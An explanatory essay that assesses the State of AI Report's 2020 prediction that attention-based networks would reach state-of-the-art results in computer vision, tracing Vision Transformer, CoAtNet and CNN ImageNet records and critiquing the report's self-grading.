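# The State of AI Report's 2020 forecast about attention models in computer vision

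## What did the report predict in October 2020, and what was already known?

Two investors, Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, have published the State of AI Report every year since 2018. Benaich runs the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, and Hogarth built a computer vision system for classifying breast cancer biopsies as his master's project at Cambridge. Each edition covers the year's research, hiring, business and politics, and ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which they grade publicly a year later. The 2020 edition has 177 slides and is dated 1 October on its cover. In it, they graded six predictions from 2019, giving four a "Yes", one a "Sort of" and one a "No". According to the running tally in State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, 33 of the 69 forecasts graded so far came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed.

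The second of the eight predictions in *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2020) was "Attention-based neural networks move from NLP to computer vision in achieving state of ..." (slide 172). NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text; computer vision deals with images and video. The slide was titled "8 predictions for the next 12 months", so the test was whether these networks would achieve state of the art results in computer vision by 1 October 2021.

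Three other entries on the slide include a figure, such as a language model with 10 trillion parameters, but this one does not. Hogarth and Benaich did not name a task, though vision has many, including sorting whole images into classes, drawing boxes around objects (detection), assigning every pixel to an object or surface (segmentation), and recognising actions in video. They also did not name a benchmark, although a state-of-the-art result is only the best published result on a particular benchmark at a particular date. They did not say whether a hybrid, a network that uses both attention and convolution, would count. This omission matters because hybrids had set records in vision well before October 2020.

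### Convolution and attention

Convolution was the method attention had to beat. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small learned filters across an image. A three-by-three filter takes a weighted sum of nine neighbouring pixels, using the same nine weights at every position, and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the operation. The design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Researchers call an assumption built into a model before it sees any data an inductive bias. *Axial-DeepLab* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) credited the success of convolution mainly to these two assumptions. Looking only at neighbours requires fewer weights and less computation, but distant parts of an image can influence each other only after many layers.

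CNNs date from the 1980s but became prominent only in 2012, when one called AlexNet beat the best existing image recognition methods by a large margin. *Transformers for Image Recognition at Scale* (Houlsby and Weissenborn, 2020) says this was made possible by large training sets such as ImageNet and by graphics processors affordable enough to supply the computation. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet accuracy is the share of test images for which a model's top guess is correct. CNNs also learned their own visual features, so engineers didn't have to design them by hand. During the 2010s, CNN-based detectors also took the lead in finding objects within images. According to *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, 2022), this made convolution the basic building block of visual recognition.

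Attention combines information in another way. In its basic form, self-attention computes the output at position $o$ as

$$y_o = \sum_{p} \mathrm{softmax}_p(q_o^{\top} k_p)\, v_p$$

Each position (a word in a sentence, a pixel in an image) starts as a vector of numbers, which three learned matrices turn into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To compute the output at position $o$, the layer scores the query at $o$ against the key at every position $p$. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. After training, a CNN filter applies the same weights to every image, whereas attention computes its weights from the image itself. Attention also lets a pixel in one corner use information from a pixel in the opposite corner in a single step.

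A transformer is a network of alternating self-attention and small feed-forward layers. Researchers introduced it in 2017 for translation, and within a few years it had replaced recurrent networks in language work. Developers usually pre-train a transformer, which means training it on a very large dataset before adapting it to a specific task. Transformers were harder to apply to images, partly because full attention compares every position with every other. If each pixel is a position, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 positions and needs about 2.5 billion comparisons in a single layer.

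### Attention in vision before the forecast

Hogarth and Benaich's own slides included two examples of attention in vision. Slide 29 shows image GPT, which OpenAI published in June 2020. It is a transformer with the design of the language model GPT-2, and it reads an image as a long sequence of pixels and fills in the missing part. In the headline they called the transformer a type of layer "more powerful than convolutions", because it can process sets of inputs and combine information more globally. This was a judgement about the architecture, and completing pictures plausibly does not show that a model leads a recognition benchmark.

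Slide 48, titled "Attention turns to computer vision tasks like object detection and segmentation", covers DETR, a detector from Facebook AI. DETR is a hybrid in which a CNN extracts features from the image, and a transformer then relates the features to one another and outputs all the boxes at once. During training, a matching procedure pairs predicted boxes with true objects, and the training signal depends on how well the pairs agree. This let the developers drop several hand-designed parts of earlier detectors, including the preset anchor boxes and the step that deletes duplicate detections. The survey *Transformers in Vision* (2021) lists DETR among the detectors with a CNN backbone, which is the part that turns an image into features.

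*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), the DETR paper, reports accuracy on par with Faster R-CNN, a well-established and heavily tuned baseline, on the COCO detection dataset. Hogarth and Benaich overstated this result when they wrote that DETR matched the best object detection models. On slide 56, they themselves credited EfficientDet-D7, a convolutional detector, with the COCO record. DETR also trained slowly and worked from coarse feature maps. In *Deformable DETR*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020) traced both problems to the way transformer attention handles image features. They made each position attend to only a few sampled points and got better results than DETR with a tenth of the training epochs, especially on small objects.

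Networks with attention had already set records on other tasks, including video classification. In *Non-local Neural Networks*, Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2017) took CNNs that classify video and inserted blocks that connect all positions, with self-attention as a special case. On Kinetics, a dataset with about 246,000 training videos of 400 kinds of human action, five blocks raised the accuracy of a 50-layer network from 71.8% to 73.8%, compared with 73.1% for a plain 101-layer network. Their best model reached 77.7%, which was higher than any earlier method that used only the frames or the frames plus estimated motion, and level with the winner of the 2017 competition, which also used sound.

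Whether attention explains this record is debatable. When the researchers removed the softmax and used plain dot products as weights, accuracy did not fall (72.9%, against 72.7% with the softmax, using one block in each case). They concluded that the long-range connections were responsible for the result and that the attention weighting was not essential.

Removing convolution entirely was harder. In 2019 Ramachandran and colleagues took ResNet-50, a standard CNN, and replaced its spatial convolutions with self-attention over a small square around each pixel, which limits the computation. This stand-alone self-attention network scored 77.6% on ImageNet against 76.9% for the original, with 18.0 million weights instead of 25.6 million. But ResNet-50 was by then a modest baseline. Hogarth and Benaich gave the ImageNet error rate in their slides as 11.5%, or 88.5% accuracy, and *Scaling Local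 Self-Attention for Parameter Efficient Visual Backbones* (2021) also places the stand-alone models behind the best convolutional classifiers.

Cordonnier and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to keep trying. According to *Transformed CNNs* (2021), they showed that a self-attention layer can express any convolutional layer if it has suitable information about relative positions and one attention head for each cell of the filter. Heads are copies of the attention operation that run in parallel with different weights. Nine heads are enough for a three-by-three filter, because each can put all its attention weight on one of the nine pixels that the filter covers, and the layer then computes exactly what the filter would. Replacing convolution with such layers therefore doesn't reduce what a network can represent, although the network may have to learn from data what is built into a CNN. Cordonnier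 and colleagues also built a small all-attention network, which *A Survey of Visual Transformers* (2021) treats as a prototype of the Vision Transformer (ViT), the Google model that cuts an image into patches and feeds them to a standard transformer.

Axial-DeepLab, from March 2020, came closest to fulfilling the forecast in advance. It split attention over the whole image into two passes, one along the columns and one along the rows. For the 224-by-224 image above, this reduces 2.5 billion comparisons to about 22 million, and information can still travel between any two points. The paper applied the method to panoptic segmentation, in which a system must label every pixel and tell individual objects apart. Performance on this task is measured by a score called panoptic quality.

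| Benchmark | Axial-DeepLab | Best earlier result listed | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes test set, no extra training data | 62.8% | 62.3% | Yes |
| Mapillary Vistas validation set | 41.1% | 40.3% | Yes |
| COCO test set | 44.2% | 47.8% | Only among "bottom-up" methods, which label pixels first and group them into objects afterwards |

The margins were small, and convolution was still in use. Wang and colleagues kept three convolutional layers at the input of Axial-DeepLab and took its output stages from Panoptic-DeepLab, the CNN system it outperformed. Their version without any spatial convolution reached 78.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the best result for a network of that kind but about ten points below the leaders.

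If hybrids of attention and convolution count, and any benchmark counts, the forecast was therefore already true when it was published. It was new only if it meant that attention models would take first place where CNNs still led, especially in ImageNet classification, or that they would take first place without using convolution.

### Four days in October

The publishers later said that they made the prediction "before Vision Transformers published", which is true, but only by a matter of days. On the same page, the State of AI Report describes attention-based networks taking over computer vision, a bigger claim than the one on slide 172.

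Google's researchers submitted the ViT paper anonymously to the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. According to ICLR's *Call For Papers*, authors had to submit an abstract by 28 September 2020 and the full paper by 8 a.m. Pacific time on 2 October. The organisers did not allow placeholder abstracts, so a real summary of the work was in the conference's system three days before Hogarth and Benaich published their report. According to ICLR's timetable, the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, were choosing papers from these abstracts between 29 September and 2 October.

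*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) was public on OpenReview, the site that hosts ICLR submissions, by 4 October, but the exact day it appeared is uncertain. On 4 October, Kilcher explained the model and its results in a half-hour YouTube video with the same title. He had made a similar video about Axial-DeepLab five weeks earlier. The paper went up on the preprint server arXiv on 22 October.

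The forecast came before publication, by any reasonable definition, but after the research had begun. The full paper was due the next morning, so the experiments were very probably finished when the slides came out. Hogarth and Benaich predicted that a result would appear when several groups were already visibly working towards one.

Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, was one of nine reviewers thanked on slide 4 of the report. He was also among the first to praise the ViT paper publicly. Neither fact is evidence that anyone connected with the forecast had seen the paper early.

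By 8 October the AI news site Synced had collected the first reactions. Karpathy saw "further steps towards deprecating ConvNets with Transformers". Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind wrote "farewell convolutions". Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who had helped create AlexNet, joked that the paper was an anonymous mathematical proof of "attention is all you need", the title of the 2017 transformer paper. Analytics India Magazine repeated the draft's reported ImageNet accuracy of 88.36% and said ViT was poised to make convolutions obsolete.

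Kilcher was enthusiastic about the model but scathing about the paper's anonymity. The experiments relied on JFT-300M, a set of about 300 million labelled images that only Google could access, so any reviewer could guess where the paper came from, and nobody outside Google could repeat the largest experiments. Synced noted that ResNet-style CNNs still dominated large-scale image recognition.

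## How does the Vision Transformer work, and did it beat convolutional networks?

Alexey Dosovitskiy and eleven colleagues at Google set out to run a text transformer on images with as few changes as possible. Earlier networks that replaced convolution with attention had needed special attention patterns to limit computation, and those patterns ran inefficiently on the chips used to train large models. The group rebuilt the axial-attention network behind Axial-DeepLab and reproduced its published accuracy, but the network was too slow on Google's processors for large experiments. Standard transformers already had fast implementations, so in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* the researchers kept the transformer almost unchanged and adapted how they fed images into it.

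### From pixels to a label

ViT first cuts an image into square patches. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, cut into patches $P$ pixels on a side, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with $P = 16$, that is 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, so it becomes a list of 768 numbers.

The linear projection then uses a learned matrix $E$ to convert each list into a vector of length $D$, the length that the transformer uses in all its layers. Because the same matrix is applied to every patch, this step is mathematically a convolution whose 16-by-16 filters move 16 pixels at a time. ViT therefore technically includes a convolution, but no later layer combines neighbouring patches with fixed filters.

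The model then adds a class token, a technique taken from the language model BERT. This is an extra vector at the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 elements. It starts with the same learned values for every image and doesn't represent any part of the picture. As it passes through the layers, it takes in information from the patches, and its final state represents the whole image.

Attention on its own ignores order: if someone shuffled the patches, the class token would come out the same. ViT therefore adds a learned vector, the position embedding, to each of the 197 elements. The input to the first layer is

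$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

where $x^1$ to $x^N$ are the flattened patches and $E_{\text{pos}}$ holds the position embeddings. The researchers numbered the patches in reading order and gave the model no rows or columns. In a quick test with five labelled images per class, this scheme reached 64.2% on ImageNet. Separate embeddings for rows and columns did no better (64.0%), and neither did embeddings of the distance between patches (64.0%). Without any position information the score was 61.4%, so the model could do a good deal with an unordered bag of patches. After training, patches in the same row or column had similar embeddings, which means that the model had recovered the grid from the data.

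The sequence then passes through $L$ identical encoder layers, each with two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard range. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only operation that moves information between elements. MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each element separately. Both steps add their input to their output, which makes deep networks easier to train.

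Inside one attention head the computation is

$$[q, k, v] = zU_{qkv}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SA}(z) = Av$$

Here $z$ is the table of 197 vectors, and the learned matrix $U_{qkv}$ produces all their queries, keys and values, each of length $D_h$ (64 in the smallest model). The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of element $j$'s value in the new version of element $i$. The only addition to the basic attention formula is dividing the scores by $\sqrt{D_h}$, which stops them from growing with the length of the vectors and pushing nearly all the weight onto a single element. The layer joins the outputs of all its heads and multiplies them by another learned matrix to produce vectors of length $D$ again.

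The table $A$ has 197² = 38,809 entries, about 65,000 times fewer than the 2.5 billion needed for single pixels. Image GPT had limited computation by shrinking the images and reducing the number of colours, and its features gave at most 72% accuracy on ImageNet.

After the last layer, a classification head turns the class token's vector into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer. For a new task, the researchers replaced the pre-trained head with a new linear layer and trained the whole model further, a step called fine-tuning. They usually enlarged the images for fine-tuning. At 518 pixels, a model with 14-pixel patches has 1,369 patches instead of 256, so the researchers had to stretch the learned grid of position embeddings to fit. Cutting the images into patches and stretching this grid were the only steps where they built in the fact that images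 have two dimensions.

They trained three sizes. In a name such as ViT-H/14, the letter gives the size and the number gives the patch width in pixels.

| Model | Layers | Vector length $D$ | Heads per layer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 12 | 768 | 12 | 86 million |
| ViT-Large | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 307 million |
| ViT-Huge | 32 | 1,280 | 16 | 632 million |

Patches reduce computation but lose some detail. In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy kept improving as patches shrank, down to single pixels. Their base-sized model reached 84.6% accuracy on ImageNet when each image was split into 50,176 single pixels. The Vision Transformer's patches were a compromise with the computing limits of 2020, and transformers can work on images without them.

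### The comparison with the best CNNs

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared ViT with two Google CNNs that had also learned from images in the private JFT-300M dataset. BiT-L (Big Transfer), a very large ResNet, learned from the labelled images. Noisy Student, a large EfficientNet (another CNN design), learned from ImageNet and from JFT images with the labels removed. The researchers removed any test-set images from the pre-training data.

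| | ViT-H/14, JFT | ViT-L/16, JFT | ViT-L/16, ImageNet-21k | BiT-L | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.55% | 87.76% | 85.30% | 87.54% | 88.4–88.5% |
| ImageNet with corrected labels | 90.72% | 90.54% | 88.62% | 90.54% | 90.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.55% | 93.90% | 93.25% | 93.51% | not reported |
| VTAB (19 small tasks) | 77.63% | 76.28% | 72.72% | 76.29% | not reported |
| Pre-training, TPUv3-core-days | 2,500 | 680 | 230 | 9,900 | 12,300 |

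On ImageNet, ViT-H/14 beat the higher CNN figure by only 0.05 points, or about 25 of the 50,000 images used to measure accuracy. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2020) reported that CNN figure, 88.5%, for an improved version of the same EfficientNet. ViT's score varied by 0.04 points across three fine-tuning runs, not counting any variation from repeating the pre-training.

When the paper first became public, ViT was behind both CNNs, with the 88.36% that Analytics India Magazine took from the anonymous October draft. By 3 December, Houlsby and Weissenborn were reporting 88.55%, which put ViT ahead. Before the end of the year, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, reached 88.61% with the EfficientNet from Noisy Student. They kept the architecture and changed only the fine-tuning procedure, so that it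 favoured weights whose near neighbours also gave a low training error. This raised the CNN's accuracy by about 0.4 points, eight times ViT's lead. The differences are too small for the ImageNet scores to show which architecture is better.

ViT did better on the other benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, ViT-H/14 beat BiT-L by one point, and scores varied by less than a tenth of a point between runs. Its lead on VTAB, where a model gets only 1,000 training examples per task, is less certain because BiT-L's score there varied by 1.7 points. ViT-H/14 was ahead on everyday photographs and on tasks that require some understanding of geometry, and about even with BiT-L on medical and satellite images. The paper also says the smaller ViT-L/16 beat BiT-L on every task, which is a slight overstatement. The two tied on ImageNet with corrected labels, and BiT-L was a hundredth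 of a point ahead on VTAB.

The difference in training computation was much larger. ViT-H/14 needed about a quarter as many TPUv3-core-days (one core of Google's third-generation AI chip running for a day) as BiT-L and a fifth as many as Noisy Student. ViT-L/16 roughly matched BiT-L's performance with about a fifteenth of the computation.

### How much of the saving came from the architecture?

Dosovitskiy and colleagues cautioned that these totals depend on the training schedule, the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) and other settings, as well as the architecture. They reported that the BiT researchers trained their ResNets for 30 passes over the data, while they themselves trained ViT-H/14 for 14.

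The researchers therefore ran a controlled study. They pre-trained seven ResNets, six ViTs and five hybrids on JFT-300M themselves, for either 7 or 14 passes, and recorded the computation that each one used. The hybrids fed the output of a ResNet-50 into a ViT in place of raw patches. Averaged over five datasets, ViT needed two to four times less computation than a ResNet to reach the same accuracy. Some of the ImageNet results show the pattern, with computation in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations):

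| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Pre-training exaFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | ViT | 80.73% | 55 |
| ResNet-50 + ViT-B/32 | Hybrid | 84.90% | 106 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT | 84.15% | 224 |
| ResNet-152, double width | CNN | 84.97% | 563 |
| ViT-L/16 | ViT | 87.12% | 1,567 |
| ResNet-50 + ViT-L/16 | Hybrid | 87.12% | 1,668 |
| ResNet-200, triple width | CNN | 87.22% | 3,306 |
| ViT-H/14 | ViT | 88.08% | 4,262 |

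Adding convolution helped small models a lot. The smallest hybrid beat ViT-B/16 with less than half the computation. Convolution made no difference for large models, where the hybrid and the pure ViT-L/16 tied at 87.12%. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because they had expected convolution to help at any size. ViT's accuracy also did not level off within the range tested.

This is better evidence for the architecture than the comparison with published CNNs, because one team trained all the models on the same data. The team trained the CNNs with Adam, an optimiser researchers rarely use for ResNets, but checked that this did not handicap them. Adam gave slightly better average results than the usual choice. But every CNN in the study was a ResNet, and the strongest CNN on ImageNet was an EfficientNet. The study therefore establishes a saving of two to four times only over ResNets,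 not over CNNs in general.

### Data in place of built-in assumptions

ViT's results depended heavily on the amount of pre-training data. The researchers pre-trained the same models on ImageNet (1.3 million images), its public superset ImageNet-21k (14 million images in 21,000 classes) and JFT-300M (303 million images), then fine-tuned each one on ImageNet. The largest models scored a little lower than in the main comparison because the researchers used smaller images in this experiment.

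| Pre-training data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.91% | 76.53% | not reported |
| ImageNet-21k | 83.97% | 85.15% | 85.13% |
| JFT-300M | 84.15% | 87.12% | 88.04% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the larger ViT did worse than the smaller one, even though the researchers had tuned three settings meant to prevent overfitting. Both were far behind the best CNN trained without extra data, which scored 85.8% according to Houlsby and Weissenborn. ViT roughly matched BiT when trained on ImageNet-21k and beat it when trained on JFT-300M. More data helped the large models much more than the small one. Going from 14 million images to 303 million added nearly three points to ViT-H/14's score and only 0.2 to ViT-B/16's.

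These three datasets differ in their classes and labels as well as in size. To isolate size, the researchers also trained on random subsets of JFT-300M with 9, 30 and 90 million images, keeping all other settings fixed. ViT-B/32 runs slightly faster than ResNet-50, so comparing them is fair. ViT-B/32 did much worse than ResNet-50 with 9 million images but better with 90 million or more. The same reversal occurred between ViT-L/16 and a large ResNet.

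The paper's explanation is that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", the assumptions built into a model's architecture. A CNN has some regularities of images built in, while ViT has to learn them from data. With few images, ViT fits accidental features of the training set instead, so the CNN's assumptions give it an advantage. With enough images, ViT learns these regularities where they hold and can depart from them where they don't.

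There is some support for this account in the trained models. In ViT's lowest layers, some attention heads attended to most of the image, while others attended only to the area close to each patch, much as an early convolutional filter does. These local heads were less pronounced in hybrids, where a ResNet had already done local processing. The tie between the large hybrid and the large ViT also supports the account, because convolution should have kept its advantage at every size if it supplied something the model could not learn from data.

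ViT needed hundreds of millions of images with the training methods that Google used in 2020, but the experiments do not show that all transformers do. Within months, researchers at Facebook had trained a similar model, DeiT, to competitive accuracy on ImageNet alone. ViT's record did depend on JFT-300M, which Google did not release, although it released its code and pre-trained models. The best ViT that used only public data scored 85.30%, more than three points below Noisy Student, but it took little compute to train, about 30 days on a standard eight-core cloud machine.

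### What the paper left undone

JFT-300M also came with labels, while language models had owed much of their success to training without labels. BERT, for instance, learns by predicting hidden words. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried a version of this for images, corrupting half the patches and training ViT-B/16 to predict the average colour of each corrupted patch. After fine-tuning, the model reached 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, two points better than training from scratch but four points worse than pre-training with labels. Pre-training this way on ImageNet instead of JFT-300M gave similar gains, so the method did not require the private dataset. They left contrastive learning to later work. In that approach, a model learns to tell whether two altered views come from the same image.

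The researchers tested ViT only on classification. They named detection and segmentation as open challenges and cited DETR as a reason to expect progress. Both tasks were harder for this design because they require precise locations and large images. ViT produces only one vector per patch, and the number of attention weights grows with the square of the number of patches.

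## Was the forecast rightly graded correct?

Hogarth and Benaich graded the forecast in the next edition of their report, published on 12 October 2021. On slide 9 they marked it "Yes" and gave one line of evidence, "Vision Transformers are #1 on ImageNet." Slide 11 contradicts that line. According to that slide, a Vision Transformer had reached 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet, but CoAtNet, a hybrid of convolution and attention, had since reached 90.88%. CoAtNet is also listed as the record holder on slide 183, in a new forecast about smaller hybrids.

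The evidence line was therefore already wrong when it was published. Hogarth and Benaich may have written it before CoAtNet's score came out in mid-September, or they may have counted CoAtNet as a kind of Vision Transformer. The second explanation is less likely because slide 11 describes ViT as "convolution-free" and CoAtNet as a combination. In either case, the mistake changes the grade only if CoAtNet doesn't count as "attention-based", the term used in the forecast.

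### What kind of network is CoAtNet?

*CoAtNet* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with five stages, each of which halves the width and height of its input. The first three stages use convolution, because full attention would be too slow while the image is still large, and the last two use transformer blocks. CoAtNet-4, a mid-sized version, has a two-layer convolutional input, followed by 14 convolutional blocks and 30 transformer blocks. The transformer blocks in the fourth stage account for most of the computation and weights.

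The attention itself also borrows from convolution. Leaving out the query, key and value matrices, the output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_{j} \frac{\exp(x_i^{\top}x_j + w_{i-j})}{\sum_{k}\exp(x_i^{\top}x_k + w_{i-k})}\, x_j$$

The term $x_i^{\top}x_j$ compares the contents of two positions, as in ordinary attention. The term $w_{i-j}$ is a learned number that depends only on the offset between the two positions. It stays the same for every image, like a weight in a convolutional filter.

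Dai and colleagues tested how much convolution and attention each contributed. They trained five networks of similar size on three passes over JFT. The networks ranged from all convolution to a ViT with the modified attention. The two that began with convolution and had two or three transformer stages fit the data best, followed by the ViT, and the all-convolution network came last. But when trained on ImageNet alone, a much smaller dataset, networks with more convolution generalised better to new images, and the ViT did much worse than the rest.

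Attention was essential to CoAtNet on the large datasets where the network set its record, so it's fair to call it attention-based, but it isn't a Vision Transformer in the sense of slide 11.

### The ImageNet record from October 2020 to October 2021

The papers allow a fairly exact reconstruction of who led on ImageNet during the forecast year.

| Date of score | Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Private data |
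|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | Noisy Student, improved version | CNN | 88.5% | JFT-300M, unlabelled |
| By 3 December 2020 | ViT-H/14 | Transformer | 88.55% | JFT-300M, labelled |
| By the end of 2020 | Noisy Student's EfficientNet, new fine-tuning | CNN | 88.61% | JFT-300M, unlabelled |
| Early 2021 | Meta Pseudo Labels | CNN | 90.2% | JFT-300M, unlabelled |
| February 2021 | NFNet-F4+ | CNN | 89.2% | JFT-300M, labelled |
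| June 2021 | ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | JFT-3B |
| 15 September 2021 | CoAtNet-7 | Hybrid | 90.88% | JFT-3B |

ViT-H/14 led for less than three months, and possibly for only a few days, before Foret and colleagues returned the lead to a CNN. The next advance was much larger and also came from a CNN. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Xie and colleagues, 2020) trained a teacher network and a student network together. The teacher labels unlabelled images, and the student learns from them. The teacher then adjusts its labelling according to how well the student does on images that came with real labels. The first version of the paper, from March 2020, reported a best ImageNet score of 86.9%. A revision, apparently from early 2021, reported 90.2%.

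This was the same EfficientNet architecture that had scored 88.4% with Noisy Student training, so nearly all of the improvement came from the training method. Pham and colleagues pointed out that ViT had beaten the previous best by only 0.05 points, while their model beat Foret and colleagues' score by 1.6 points. Their model also achieved the best score on ImageNet with corrected labels, 91.02% against ViT's 90.72%. Training it took 2,048 cores about 11 days, or roughly 22,500 TPUv3-core-days, nine times as many as ViT-H/14 needed.

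NFNet, the CNN in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization (2021)*, scored a point less than Meta Pseudo Labels. The order of the two results makes little difference, since a CNN held the record either way. CNNs led for more than five months of the forecast year, from the end of December or earlier until June.

The Vision Transformer listed at 90.45% on slide 11 is ViT-G/14, from the June 2021 paper *Scaling Vision Transformers*. It has 1.84 billion weights, almost three times as many as ViT-H/14. Dai and colleagues read off a graph that its training took more than 30,000 TPUv3-core-days. It led Meta Pseudo Labels by about a quarter of a percentage point, or about 125 of the 50,000 test images.

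ViT-G/14 held the record for about three months. Dai and colleagues had reported 89.77% in an earlier version of their CoAtNet paper, then trained larger models on JFT-3B, Google's larger successor to JFT-300M. CoAtNet-6 equalled ViT-G/14's score with less than a quarter of the computation, and CoAtNet-7 beat it with about two thirds. The new scores came out 16 days before the forecast's deadline.

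Every model in the table relied on Google's private data, so outsiders could not repeat the training. The successive records are also weak evidence about architecture, because the data, model size and training method changed along with it.

### Comparing networks trained on the same data

Dai and colleagues' tables allow a comparison of different types of network on roughly the same dataset. The best scores they list for each type are below, with Meta Pseudo Labels added.

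| Training data besides ImageNet | Best CNN | Best transformer without later convolution | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet-21k (public) | 86.8% | 86.4% | 88.56% |
| JFT-300M (private) | 89.2% with labels, 90.2% without | 88.55% | 89.77% |
| JFT-3B (private) | None listed | 90.45% | 90.88% |

In every row with a CNN, the CNN beats the pure transformer. ViT-G/14 set its record after training on a dataset for which no CNN result is listed, so the record doesn't show that a CNN would have done worse with the same images. Dai and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no variant of ViT had beaten the best CNNs on ImageNet given equal data and computation.

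NFNet is the most direct challenge to the original ViT result. Trained on the same labelled images as ViT-H/14, it scored 0.65 points higher with about a quarter less computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google had trained all their models, including the ResNets, with strong weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. The NFNet team found that strong weight decay was harmful in pre-training and recommended starting with none. The ResNets in Google's controlled study may therefore have performed below their potential, which would exaggerate ViT's two- to fourfold saving in computation. But the two teams used different networks and settings, so this is only a possibility.

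None of this counts against the forecast. Hogarth and Benaich predicted state-of-the-art results without requiring equal data or computation, so a record that depends on a larger private dataset still fits their prediction.

### Three readings of the forecast

Since the forecast named no benchmark and no type of attention model, the grade depends on how one fills the gaps.

| Reading | Met? | Evidence |
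|---|---|---|
| An attention model sets a record on any vision benchmark | Yes, but hybrids had done so before the forecast | Several tasks |
| An attention model holds the ImageNet record at some point in the year | Yes | ViT-H/14, ViT-G/14 and CoAtNet |
| A pure transformer holds the ImageNet record at the deadline | No | CoAtNet passed ViT-G/14 on 15 September |

The loosest reading is too easily satisfied to be a useful test, but even for that reading the evidence is more mixed than the ViT paper suggests. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* lists BiT-L as the best earlier model on every dataset in its main comparison except ImageNet. But on 3 October 2020, the day after the conference deadline, Foret and colleagues posted results for a CNN that beat ViT-H/14 on CIFAR-100, by 96.08% to 94.55%, and on the easier CIFAR-10, by 99.70% to 99.50%. ViT-H/14 was ahead on a set of cat and dog breeds,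 by 97.56% to 97.10%, and the two were about even on flowers.

Stronger examples came later in the year. In their 2021 report, Hogarth and Benaich cite Segmenter for segmentation and Swin Transformer for object detection. They also cite Point Transformer, which labels the parts of three-dimensional scenes. It beat the previous best result on one standard test by 3.3 points.

Under the strictest reading, the forecast missed by 16 days and 0.43 points. But that reading requires the model to be free of convolution and to still hold the state-of-the-art result on the last day. The forecast's words, "attention-based" and "achieving", imply neither condition.

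The fairest test is whether an attention-based model held the ImageNet record at some point in the year. CNNs had become prominent through their results on ImageNet and still led on it in October 2020, so a change of leader there was significant. ViT-H/14's margin was too small to justify the grade by itself, but ViT-G/14 then led for three months before losing the record to another network that relied on attention. An attention-based model therefore also held the record at the deadline, if hybrids count.

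The original wording also supports the grade. Hogarth and Benaich predicted that attention would "move from NLP" to vision, and ViT was an unusually literal case, since Google's researchers took its Base and Large configurations directly from BERT. The scorecard on slide 9 leaves this phrase out. It also changes "results" to "result", which makes the forecast slightly easier to satisfy. Neither change affects the grade, and slide 11 quotes the sentence in full, so readers could check it.

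"Yes" was the right grade, but the evidence line would have been more accurate if it had said that attention-based models took the ImageNet record during the year and that a hybrid model now held it.

### How reliable is the report's grading?

Hogarth and Benaich graded their own forecast. According to State of AI Report's account of its method, each forecast specifies an event, a threshold and a deadline, and the authors grade it as a hit, a partial or a miss. A partial was right in direction but failed a specific condition. The publishers acknowledge that the grading involves judgement and advise readers to be suspicious of the partials.

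Some of the other predictions graded correct are doubtful too. One on the 2020 list was that the first language model with 10 trillion parameters, the learned weights that set a model's size, would appear. Hogarth and Benaich graded this "Yes" in 2021 because Microsoft had shown that it could train models of up to 32 trillion parameters, though they added that it was unclear whether such models could learn better representations than existing ones. Showing that a system can train a model of a given size is weak evidence that anyone has built a useful one. In its coverage of the 2021 report, VentureBeat listed Wudao as the largest language model to date, with 1.75 trillion parameters, less than a fifth of the predicted size, so a partial grade would have been more accurate.

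The publishers graded a forecast from the 2021 list similarly. It predicted that small hybrids would match CoAtNet-7's 90.88% accuracy with a tenth of its 2.44 billion weights. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, the full scorecard, counts this as a hit because MaxViT reached 89.53% with 475 million weights. MaxViT missed both thresholds, since it was 1.35 points less accurate and used about a fifth of the weights. The publishers define such a result as a partial.

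They also say that they never edit the original wording after publication. The scorecard preserves the 2020 sentence about attention, but the slides have reworded other forecasts. The 2021 slide adds the word "dense" to the description of the 10-trillion-parameter model. According to the scorecard, the 2024 slides broadened a forecast about an AI company acquiring a chip company to "acquires or builds".

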